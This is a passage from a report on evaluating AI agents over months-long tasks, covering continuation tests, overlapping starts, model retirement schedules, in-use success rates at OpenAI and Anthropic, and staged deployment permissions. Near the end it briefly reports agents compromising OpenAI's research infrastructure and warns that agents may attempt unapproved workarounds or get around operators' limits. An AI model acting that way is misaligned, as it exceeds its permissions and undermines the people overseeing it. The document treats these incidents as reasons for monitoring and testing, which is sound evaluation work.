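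The same experiment shows that inherited work can also make a model look better than it is. When Kimi K3 went first and Qwen took over at 45%, the pair solved 72.6%, almost as many as Kimi alone. A continuation test from those checkpoints would have made Qwen look about as good as Kimi, because Kimi had already done the hard part. Evaluators should use several checkpoints, including an early one, and treat the run from the beginning as the better measure of the new model's own ability.

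### Notes written for another model

An agent on a long project keeps notes, which may be more or less useful to a successor than to the agent that wrote them. In the experiments with interrupted programming tasks, successors that received only the files had to work out what their predecessor had already tried. With only the files, Qwen3.6-27B needed a median of 99 actions and tool responses to finish, and it solved 46.4% of the tasks. When it also had a full log, the median fell to 41 and it solved 52.5%.

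The predecessor was also Qwen3.6-27B, so an interruption can harm a run even if the model stays the same. In *AstronOS*, Nie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case when they split the planning of a software update into three sessions, all with one model. Their system, which keeps a checked record of decisions, passed 14 of 15 runs, compared with two when the full history was replayed and none with a plain summary. The size of the difference is uncertain because the test used only five tasks, the developers were testing their own product, and they collected the runs with summaries later than the others. *Switch-SWE* (2026) reports a related problem in programming, where all seven agent set-ups completed fewer tasks, at higher cost, when they had to return to an unfinished task after working on others.

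These results are why the evaluator should restart the old model in a continuation test. If only the new model is interrupted, the evaluator may mistake the effects of the interruption for a weakness of the new model.

The table from the Amazon study shows that more information does not always help the successor. Removing the history helped a stronger model that took over from a weaker one. In the opposite direction, removing it lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate from 81.0% to 75.4% when Luna continued Sol's work. A compromise is to store the history in a file that the successor can search. When Kimi K3 took over from Qwen at 30%, this raised its success rate to 62.0%, from 47.8% with everything in its context. An evaluator with the resources should run the continuation test with at least two kinds of notes and report both results.

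A model can do better or worse when it takes over another model's history. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) at the bank NatWest had nine models write the final reply in each other's short conversations, then compared each reply with the one the same model wrote after its own conversation. In a test of following accumulated instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 7.6 points lower when it took over from GPT-5 nano, while GPT-5 nano scored 13.1 points higher when it took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 72 pairings, 18 showed a statistically significant effect, compared with about four expected by chance. Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying old conversations through a candidate model before an upgrade. This costs far less than a continuation test and could show which handovers need a closer look.

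### A harness tuned to the old model

After weeks of work with one model, engineers have usually adjusted the instructions and tools to suit it, so a new model starts at a disadvantage that has nothing to do with its weights. METR found signs of this when it ran five models on the same tasks in its old and new software. Only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old software.

One remedy is to allow a fixed number of hours to adapt the harness to the new model, using practice tasks rather than the project itself. A more thorough one is to run both models in both harnesses, which doubles the number of runs but separates the effect of the model from that of the harness. A customer who does not plan to change the harness can skip both, because the new model would have the same disadvantage when they used it.

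### Overlapping starts

Starting each new model from the beginning means it doesn't inherit an earlier model's work, but models that start at different times work in different conditions. For example, a shop that opens in October will have a different first eight weeks from one that opens in January.

During a 24-week task, for example, model A might be released in week 0, B in week 8 and C in week 16. The evaluator starts five runs of each model on its release day. The evaluator also starts five new runs of A alongside B, and five more alongside C, as a common baseline. The evaluator scores every run after 8, 16 and 24 weeks of work, using milestones or another measure of partial progress.

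| Calendar week | Comparisons with the same start date | Confounded by calendar time | Runs started | Agent-weeks used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | None | 5 | 40 |
| 16 | B and A after 8 weeks | B and the first runs of A after 8 weeks | 15 | 160 |
| 24 | B and A after 16 weeks; C and A after 8 | C and B after 8 weeks | 25 | 360 |
| 32 | B and A after 24 weeks; C and A after 16 | C and B after 16 weeks | 25 | 520 |
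| 40 | C and A after 24 weeks | C and B after 24 weeks | 25 | 600 |

In week 24, the evaluator can publish a complete result for A, a 16-week comparison with B and early results for C. From week 16 onwards, the evaluator can also make comparisons with runs of A that started on other dates, but these are confounded in the same way.

The fresh runs of A are expensive. At the $3 an hour that the app-publishing agent spent while waiting for Apple, a 24-week run costs about $12,000. All 25 runs would cost about $302,000, compared with $181,000 if A started only in week 0. The cheaper version is enough for a software project in a sealed environment, where the date makes no difference, but a fair comparison for a shop requires the additional runs.

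Suppose models B and C are each tested alongside companion runs of model A and scored out of 100 after eight weeks. B averages 50, and its companion runs average 40. C starts later, in a busier season, and averages 60, while its companion runs average 55. C scored 10 points higher than B, but it beat A by only 5 points under the same conditions, while B beat A by 10. The best estimate is therefore that C is 5 points worse than B.

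This assumes that a busy season raises every model's score by the same amount, which may be wrong if one model handles crowds especially well. The estimate is also noisy because it combines four averages. If the scores from runs of the same model have a standard deviation of 10 points, the estimate's standard error is 8.9 points, so we can't tell from the example whether B or C is better. Even for A and B, which start together, the difference would have to be about 20 points for five runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The design is most useful for finding out whether a new model is much better.

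### Platform trials in medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem when new drugs appear faster than they can set up trials. A platform trial tests several treatments for one disease under a single master protocol, with a shared control group, and treatments can enter or leave during the trial. *Including non-concurrent control patients in the analysis of platform trials* notes that adding a treatment takes less time and money than setting up a new trial. An evaluator's equivalent of the master protocol is one set of instructions, budgets, scoring rules and rules for human help that applies to every new model. Assignment should also be random, as in a trial, so if each batch has ten shops, chance should decide which five the new model gets.

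Much of the statistical debate about these trials concerns non-concurrent controls, the control patients who enrolled before a treatment joined. Including them increases the trial's power at no extra cost, but *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* explains that it can bias the comparison if the standard of care, the kind of patient or the season has changed. *Developing generic templates to shape the future* adds that the potential gain is larger the later a treatment enters.

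The first two batches of A are non-concurrent controls for model C. Suppose those batches averaged 40 points each and the third batch averaged 55. Comparing C with all 15 runs of A instead of the last five would reduce the standard error from 6.3 to 5.2 points. But it would also lower A's average from 55 to 45, so C would appear to lead by 15 points when its true lead is 5.

*Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials with continuous endpoints* describes a regression that can adjust for such changes by estimating a separate effect for each time period. In the five-batch plan, this gives the same result as comparing C with only the A runs that started with it, so the earlier runs add nothing. The earlier runs help if a few more runs of B also start in week 16, because B, like A, can then be compared across the two dates.

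The way researchers assess patients can also change during a trial. Likewise, people who grade agents' work may become stricter or get used to machine-written reports. An evaluator can check for this by holding back some of A's early work and mixing it with C's when the graders score C.

A frozen snapshot of a model stays the same for as long as its developer offers it, unlike the control group in a platform trial, which can change when ordinary treatment improves. However, copies of an agent may fail together, whereas patients usually respond to a treatment independently.

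### Anchor tasks

Repeating a 24-week task on every model soon becomes too expensive. Evaluators can detect changes in the test itself more cheaply by running the same small set of shorter tasks, called anchor tasks, on every model and whenever the harness changes.

If an old model with unchanged weights scores 60% on the anchor tasks in March and 68% in September, the cause may be a new version of the harness, a change in how the provider runs the model, or chance. A new model that scores 75% in September is therefore about 7 points better than the old one. Without the second run, the evaluator would have credited the new model with a 15-point improvement.

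METR had something close to a set of anchor tasks when it expanded its suite in January 2026. It kept 102 of its 170 older tasks unchanged, revised 53 and dropped 15. It also ran three models on the new suite in both the old and the new software. Each model's time horizon was nearly the same in both (116 and 119 minutes for o3), which supports METR's view that the software caused little of the overall change in time horizons.

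Anchor tasks have to cover a range of lengths because the best models' time horizon grows about tenfold a year, and tasks soon become too easy. The evaluator should replace a few at a time and run at least one model on both the old and new versions of the set. The evaluator should also keep the tasks private, or developers may train on them. Even a good set can't replace the fresh runs of A in a shop test, because a short task won't show a change in the shop's customers.

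### Which designs researchers have tried

Researchers have run continuation tests on agents many thousands of times, but mostly on programming tasks that take minutes or hours. The *AgentBaton* experiments, for example, stopped each agent after two hours. None of the studies above used a project that had already lasted for months, where the notes would be longer and the old mistakes harder to trace.

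Akkil and colleagues started their five simulated towns in parallel, so no town could benefit from starting when the live news and weather were more favourable. Anthropic's office shop and the biology trial both switched models partway through, but neither kept a comparison group on the old model.

The proposal to use overlapping starts, with fresh runs of an older model, is based on an analogy with platform trials. No published evaluation of agents appears to have used this design, and nobody has tested the statistical adjustments on agents' results. Anyone planning such a test should first simulate it with invented data, as designers of platform trials do, according to *Statistical Modeling to Adjust for Time Trends in Adaptive Platform Trials*.

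### Snapshots that disappear

All of these designs except stopping require continued access to an older model. When METR introduced its new suite in January 2026, it re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out the other 19 because they were no longer publicly available, would have needed major changes to the harness, or had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. METR did run one GPT-4 snapshot and o1-preview on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew those models, but it had to use its old software.

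The notice that developers give varies a lot:

| Model | Released | Notice given | Last day or planned last day | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |

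In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It also says it will keep most current models until at least a given date, usually a year after release. These dates apply to the services Anthropic runs itself. Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages have their own schedules, so a model may last longer there. The terms can also change, as an earlier edition promised at least six months' notice.

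OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised versions, but may give only two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to move faster for safety or legal reasons. The notice and retirement dates for GPT-4.1 are only three months apart, so evaluators should use the published date for each snapshot rather than the general rule. Under its rules as of May 2026, Google Cloud announces a model's retirement date once the next stable version is out. It blocks new users a month before that date, which could prevent another team from repeating a result.

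Sixty days is much less than 24 weeks, so an evaluator has to check how long each model is guaranteed to be available before starting. A 24-week test that begins on 3 December 2026 ends on 20 May 2027. Anthropic guarantees Claude Opus 4.6 only until 5 February and Claude Opus 4.7 until 16 April, so either could become unavailable during the test. Claude Opus 4.8 is guaranteed until 28 May, eight days after the test ends.

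The reference model in an overlapping design has to last even longer. If model A is guaranteed to be available for one year, batches that start in weeks 0, 8, 16 and 24 will finish in time, but a batch that starts in week 32 would end in week 56. A newer model must therefore take over as the reference by week 32, and the two models should share at least one start date so that later results can be compared with earlier ones.

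### Preserved weights and continued access

Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models takes away ones that researchers need for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model, and of those with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It could therefore offer an old model again one day, but until it does, evaluators can't run tests on that model.

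Anthropic has gone further for Claude Opus 3. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model officially retired on 5 January 2026 but is still available to paying users of Anthropic's chat service, and to others on request through the API (the interface for software). Anthropic has not promised this for every model, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it keeps running. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date.

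A model whose weights anyone can download avoids the problem, since the evaluator can keep a copy and run it for years. KC and Budathoki ran all of their models this way. Such a model would make a dependable reference for overlapping starts if it is strong enough to make progress on the task, because results from a model that always fails in the first week can't show whether conditions have become easier or harder.

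### What to secure before starting

The evaluator should get written confirmation that the exact model snapshot will remain available until several weeks after the planned end of the test, to leave time for restarts. If the developer won't confirm this, the evaluator can ask for the price of dedicated capacity or choose a different model. The evaluator should also try to arrange early access to the successor, so that a parallel run can begin on release day. The budget should include the old model's runs that will overlap with the new model's, because these are easy to cut once people are more interested in the new model.

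The surrounding software can also disappear or change. OpenAI scheduled its online evaluation tools and customers' stored prompts for removal on 30 November 2026. A version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 no longer accepts the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Evaluators should therefore keep their own copies of the harness, instructions, tasks and scoring programs, and use a fixed version of every service.

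Evaluators should store checkpoints in ordinary files that a different model or harness can read, and try restoring one in the first week. They should also have the old model complete the anchor tasks at the start of the test. Sixty days' notice is enough time to repeat a set of short tasks, but not to recover if evaluators discover in week 20 that nobody ran them at the start.

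## Measuring agents while they are in use

A company that already relies on agents can measure their performance on the work it gives them. Its staff may assign thousands of tasks a month, and the logs record the outcomes of many of them. These measurements can continue when a new model arrives. However, the evaluator no longer chooses the tasks, so the results depend on both the agent's ability and what people decide to delegate.

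### Taking a monthly sample

The procedure has five steps:

1. List every assignment people gave to agents that month, including abandoned ones, and draw a random sample. Long assignments are rare, so sample them more heavily and correct for this when calculating overall rates.
2. Estimate from the request alone how long a skilled person would need. Someone who has watched the agent struggle may overestimate the length. Specialists should do a few of the tasks themselves to check the estimates.
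3. Judge the outcome from the work, for example by whether an experiment ran correctly. Count unclear outcomes separately.
4. Record each human intervention and what kind it was, because correcting a bad plan is very different from approving a login.
5. Note the model snapshot and the harness, and repeat the process each month with the same rules.

With 200 assignments a month and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about seven percentage points. The rate would have to change by about 14 points from one month to the next for the evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Assignments from one person or project often succeed or fail together, which makes the real margin wider.

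Months-long projects need another rule because many will be unfinished when the evaluator counts successes. Suppose a company gives agents 20 projects in September. By the end of November, eight have succeeded, four have failed and eight are still going. The success rate among finished projects is 67%, but the final rate for all 20 could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. The evaluator should group projects by starting month and follow each group to the end, noting any change of model.

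### When people delegate harder work

As agents improve, people trust them with harder work, which can hide the improvement. In this invented example, the agent gets better at both short and long tasks, but its overall success rate stays the same:

| Tasks | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Under one hour | 56 of 80 (70%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Over four hours | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| All | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

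The evaluator can correct for this by applying each month's success rates to the same mixture of tasks. With March's mixture, the October agent would have succeeded 80% of the time.

This correction works only if tasks in the same row are equally hard in both months. But people may learn which four-hour tasks agents do well and stop delegating the others, which raises the rate even if the agent hasn't changed. When a new model arrives, the company can separate this effect from the difference between the models by sending a random half of its assignments to the old model for a few weeks. People should write down each assignment before they find out which model will get it.

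### OpenAI's agents from March to October

The most detailed public figures come from OpenAI's research staff, who use coding agents every day. In its November 2026 update on research acceleration, OpenAI estimates that agents' unaided success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Success depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's three main examples with two more that the Russian technology site iXBT gives in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

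| Kind of work | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

These differences are large enough that a change in what researchers delegate could greatly change an agent's success rate, even if its ability stayed the same. If monitoring rose from 30% to 60% of an agent's assignments, and writing code for running models fell from 70% to 40%, its success rate would rise from 41% to 57%. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the increase, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

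For its September post, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI system that investigates each session, to judge whether the agent had succeeded. It measured difficulty by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Even with 50 independent sessions, a 46% success rate has a margin of error of about 14 points.

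Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the result a lot. If 300 of 1,000 tasks were unclear and agents succeeded at 46% of the other 700, the true rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. OpenAI does not report what share it left out.

The classifier will also make mistakes. Let p be the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the classifier recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

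observed rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If s is 90% and f is 15%, an observed 46% means a true rate of about 41%, and an observed 23% means about 11%. With these invented error rates, the agents' success rate would have almost quadrupled rather than doubled. Experts have to check a sample of the classifier's decisions to estimate s and f. They need to be thorough, because TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct.

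The September and November figures aren't directly comparable. In September, a success could include human help, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had at least one intervention. The November rates count only what agents did on their own.

### Real work and benchmark horizons

Benchmarks suggest that agents can handle much longer tasks than measurements of their actual use do. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, puts the 80% time horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and nine minutes for Google's. He calculates that estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times as long for OpenAI, or almost nine hours, and 41 times as long for Google. Google published a chart like OpenAI's with its Gemini 4 Argon model, but for only one period.

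METR's logistic formula gives a rough check on the internal figure. If we place OpenAI's two success rates at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale, the curves through them give these horizons:

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The October figure agrees with Naam's, but this is partly luck, because he adjusted OpenAI's data upwards and this calculation does not. The 80% horizons are also much less certain than the 50% horizons, because they lie well below the two task lengths used to draw each curve.

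Naam also argues that real-world progress is much slower than forecast, and the table supports this for the 80% horizon. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from the recent benchmark rate of 3.6 months. Agents became much more likely to complete tasks of several hours without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The same pattern could appear if researchers began giving agents harder tasks of the same length.

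The factor of 33 is much less certain than it looks, partly because nobody measured the nine-hour horizon directly. That horizon is an estimate based on a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. A score's nine-point uncertainty therefore becomes a factor of about 3.5 in the estimated horizon. The longest 80% horizon Naam gives from METR's own chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's internal figure, though Claude Mythos Preview is an older model from another company.

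OpenAI and METR may also define human time differently. OpenAI does not say how much expertise its estimates assume. If they assume someone who already knows its code, and that person works ten times faster than METR's generally skilled programmer, the gap would shrink from 33 to 3.3.

Real assignments can also be ambiguous or impossible, which can greatly shorten the measured 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible, the agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a curve as flat as October's, this makes the 80% horizon about an eighth as long. A classifier that misses some successes has a similar effect. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for unsuitable tasks and faulty tools, and he reports that the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. But if another 5% of all tasks were impossible and he missed them, the horizon should be about 1.5 times as long.

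Together, these differences could explain most of the gap or only a small part of it. OpenAI could find out by taking 100 assignments its researchers had delegated, writing clear instructions and automatic tests for them, and running the agent again. It could also time both its own engineers and outside programmers on the tasks. Until someone does this, Naam's comparison gives companies a good reason not to plan their work around a benchmark horizon, but it is weak evidence that benchmarks overstate agents' abilities by a factor of 33.

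Neither side of the comparison includes months-long work. Extending October's curve to a 500-hour project gives a success rate of about 3%, but the curve is based on two task lengths, and 500 hours is almost 90 times the longer one.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic tracks the share of its research work that its model Claude leads. Rodriguez reports in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that this share rose from almost nothing early in 2026 to about a quarter by August, with people still supervising. The figure measures how much responsibility Anthropic gives its agents but not how often they succeed.

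METR, an outside group, has examined Anthropic's progress more closely. It worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad que antes* (2026). METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down.

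METR's list of the evidence, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing and staff numbers, code output, spending on agents, and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

METR used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index to compare how fast the company's models gained points before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering other evidence as well, METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

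METR's best guess is that using AI in research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. For example, if progress is twice as fast with AI, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

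Rodriguez reports another objection, from Toby Ord, who points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump, Ord estimates that underlying progress is about 1.4 times as fast as before. For example, if an index that normally gains 10 points a year gains 14 from ordinary progress and another five from a larger training run, progress looks 1.9 times as fast, but the extra five points will not recur every year. METR repeated its analysis with different benchmarks, models and statistical methods, and nearly always found that progress was about twice as fast as before. This makes the result less likely to depend on any one of those choices, but it doesn't show how long the faster rate will last.

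Employees' estimates were far higher. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This could be true even if the company's overall progress only doubled. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would take about half as long. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence. METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its broad questions in an earlier review of Anthropic's claims about automated research.

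METR's finding concerns the speed of improvement, mostly on tasks that are easy to score, not how well an agent would do if left to work for months. Staff told METR that AI mainly helps researchers and does little research entirely on its own.

### What embedded evaluators gain and lose

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer, with access to its staff, internal data and unreleased models. Anthropic has committed to admitting them. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish describes METR's assessment as separate from that commitment. METR's work still shows what such access can offer.

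The greatest advantage is getting results sooner. METR's data included scores for three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. An evaluator who waited for the public release would have had no results for any of them when METR published. Adding internal models also raised the estimated speed-up to 1.9 from the 1.7 that Anthropic had given with its Haiku 5.5 model.

An embedded evaluator could also run long tests before a model's release. The first of the three models finished training by the end of July, at least 97 days before METR published. A 13-week test takes 91 days, so an evaluator who started one on July 31 would have finished before anyone outside could use the model.

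Evaluators with inside access can also correct a developer's public claims. METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

In return, Anthropic could remove anything non-public from METR's report. METR wrote about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still describe its access and state whether its findings depended on redacted material. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. Readers can partly check the 1.9 figure, but they mostly have to trust METR's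 judgement on the 80% share attributed to AI.

Inside access does not always lead to redactions like these. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from a few noted exceptions. That exercise covered the risks from agents inside the companies, which may have required revealing fewer commercial secrets than explaining what makes research faster.

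An evaluator who works this closely with a company also depends on it. METR takes no payment from developers, but they give it access and free use of their models. A developer that dislikes a report can refuse to take part next time. Two Anthropic employees met METR's team often, collected data and helped with the analysis. They probably prevented some mistakes, but may also have influenced which explanations METR took seriously.

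Some of these problems have practical remedies. Before work starts, the evaluator and the company can agree on which results the evaluator may always publish, such as the main estimate and its uncertainty. A second evaluator with the same access can check the redacted evidence, and the company can release that evidence after a year, when it will be less useful to competitors.

### Benchmark indices at each release

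Most evaluators will never have inside access, so they need measures that are available soon after a release. A combined index such as Epoch AI's is one of the fastest measures, because its benchmarks take hours or days to run. OpenAI has its own index, which includes private tests. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 on Epoch AI's since late 2024. The indexes use different benchmarks and the rates cover different periods, so the larger number does not show that OpenAI is improving faster than its competitors.

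These rates imply that the 80% horizon doubles every 3.7 or 4.3 months, using Naam's rule that a five-point gain corresponds to one doubling. Both figures are close to recent estimates from METR's tasks, but the rule comes from METR's results, so the agreement isn't independent evidence that agents are improving at months-long work.

An index is more useful for deciding when to repeat a long test. An evaluator could repeat it whenever the best score rises by five points, and run only the anchor tasks after smaller gains. But a new model can score higher on the index and still do worse at a particular job, as when Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than its predecessor in the simulated vending business. A company that uses an agent for a particular job should therefore include a short version of that job among its anchor tasks.

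### Perplexity during training

OpenAI has proposed a measure that developers can read even earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests that developers publish how well their models predict text after pretraining. In this first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of data. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the correct token at position i in a text of N tokens, then

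log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower score means better predictions. Pachocki reports a score of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which means the model assigns the correct token a probability of 37% on average (using the geometric mean). GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a recent model scored about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47%. The text is OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of the training data.

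Pachocki argues that new abilities tend to appear as perplexity falls. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematical results at about 0.76, and he expects further large changes at around 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes that developers agree not to go below certain values until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models. But nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which values. Many other things improved at the same time, so the lower perplexity may not have caused the mathematical results.

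Pachocki acknowledges that scores from different developers are hard to compare. One reason is that models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss (the sum in the formula, without the minus sign) of 200,000. If one divides the file into 250,000 tokens and the other into 200,000, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. Dividing the loss by the file's size in bytes removes this difference. Microsoft avoided the problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, divided into the same tokens. The model scored 0.819, which thezvi reports is close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

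A bigger problem for evaluating months-long work is that perplexity leaves out everything developers do after pretraining. Thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In that time, developers taught models to reason at length and to use tools. GPT-5, which came out between the two, had a time horizon about 60 times as long as GPT-4's.

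Perplexity also does not directly show whether an agent keeps good notes, recovers from mistakes or notices that its goal has changed. Pachocki himself writes that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. Google DeepMind researchers say that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

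A large drop in the score during training suggests that a stronger model is coming. Evaluators may see this months before the model's release, so they can start building longer tasks. But if the score has hardly changed, they can't conclude that the next agent will be much like the last one.

### Problems that appear only in use

Benchmarks and training measures also miss problems that arise only when agents run for a long time in ordinary conditions. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused deployment of an internal model that could work for long periods, after incidents that its earlier tests had not revealed. That month, OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to its September post, the company shut down a service used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two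 weeks.

Tests miss such problems partly because they cover very little running time. Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong once in every 2,000 hours of work. A test of 300 one-hour runs has only a 14% chance of catching it. Infobae reports that in October each OpenAI researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent-workdays per calendar day. At that rate, 100 researchers would generate 4,560 agent-hours a day and could expect two or three such failures daily.

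Short runs may also leave out the conditions that cause a failure. An agent that can't reach a file it needs may stop if its test ends ten minutes later. With a week left, it has time to try many workarounds, including some its operator would not have approved.

The monthly success rate can miss these failures, because an agent can finish an assignment and break a rule on the way. A company should monitor every run for serious problems, record near misses, and turn each incident into a test for the next model. It should also limit what agents can access, because in real use the first sign of a problem may be actual damage.

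Some problems take time to develop, however heavily the agents are used. If a thousand agents all start on the same day, a fault that appears in week ten may affect all of them at once. Starting a few agents several weeks before the others would give the company time to find the fault and fix it.

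## Deciding on deployment before a long test has finished

A company that starts a few agents early and waits before adding more is already acting on incomplete evidence. Customers also have incomplete evidence when they decide how long an agent may run without anyone checking its work, as do developers and regulators when they decide whether to release a more capable model.

These decisions need different evidence. A customer wants to know how dependable one agent is at one job, so they should worry more about overestimating it, although they can go back to daily checks if it does badly. A release puts a model in the hands of people with many different aims, and the developer can't undo what those people have done with it. The danger of a release depends on the most the model can do, even if it succeeds only occasionally, so the developer should worry more about underestimating it.

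### A day, a week, then four weeks

Suppose a chain of shops wants an agent to order stock unattended for each branch, four weeks at a time. The chain can let the agent work alone for a day at first, then a week, then four weeks, extending the time only after a test of the new length. In each test, 29 copies of the agent each work for a different branch. Staff watch and can stop a copy, but they don't help it, and a copy they have to stop has failed.

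The company also writes down beforehand what counts as a serious failure, such as buying $2,000 of stock that a branch can't sell or using an account without permission. With a week for set-up and invented review times, the schedule looks like this:

| Permission | Pass rule for the 29 test runs | Running time | Review | Earliest permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | No serious failures | 1 day | 3 days | Day 11 |
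| One week | No serious failures | 7 days | 7 days | Day 25 |
| Four weeks | No serious failures, and less than 1.5 times as many minor errors in week four as in week one | 28 days | 14 days | Day 67 |

As in the online-shop example, 29 clean runs give 95% confidence in a success rate of at least 90% at that length, provided the branches are independent. Each length needs its own test because an agent with a 90% chance of getting through a day has only a 48% chance of getting through a week, even if the daily risk stays constant. The rule about minor errors is meant to catch problems that build up.

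The whole schedule takes 1,044 agent-days. At the $3 an hour assumed for earlier long runs, that costs about $75,000 for each model.

Strict rules also reject good agents. An agent that succeeds 98% of the time at every length has only a 17% chance of completing all three tests without a serious failure. If the company uses 46 runs in each test and allows one failure per test, it can be equally confident in agents that pass. The good agent's chance of passing rises to 45%, and the cost rises to about $119,000.

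### When every new model starts again

If a new model arrives every 61 days and the company switches to it immediately, no agent ever gets permission to run for four weeks, because the company replaces each one six days before it would qualify and then starts over. The company can use week-long runs for 36 of every 61 days, and it can't leave any agent unattended for the first 11 days after each switch.

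The simplest solution is to keep using the old agent, with the permission it has earned, until the new one has earned the same. The company also has to finish testing each model even after its successor comes out. It would then always have an agent that can run for four weeks, though that agent would usually be one release behind the newest.

The company could also run a single set of 29 four-week tests and review them after one day, one week and four weeks. Permission for four weeks would then come on day 49, 12 days before the next release. But 29 agents would already be several days into a long run before anyone had finished reviewing their first day. This may be acceptable if the previous model passed every test and staff can stop the runs quickly, but it is a poor way to introduce the company's first agent.

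Longer permissions require longer tests, so the problem returns. A 13-week test, with a week of set-up and three weeks of review, ends on day 119. By then, one newer model has been released and another is due in three days.

### What evidence can carry over

A company can reuse its tasks, scoring rules and definitions of failure when it tests a new model. It can also reuse most of its evidence about limits outside the agent, such as a bank's cap on daily spending. But a more capable model may find a way around a limit that stopped its predecessor, so the company should test those limits again with each model.

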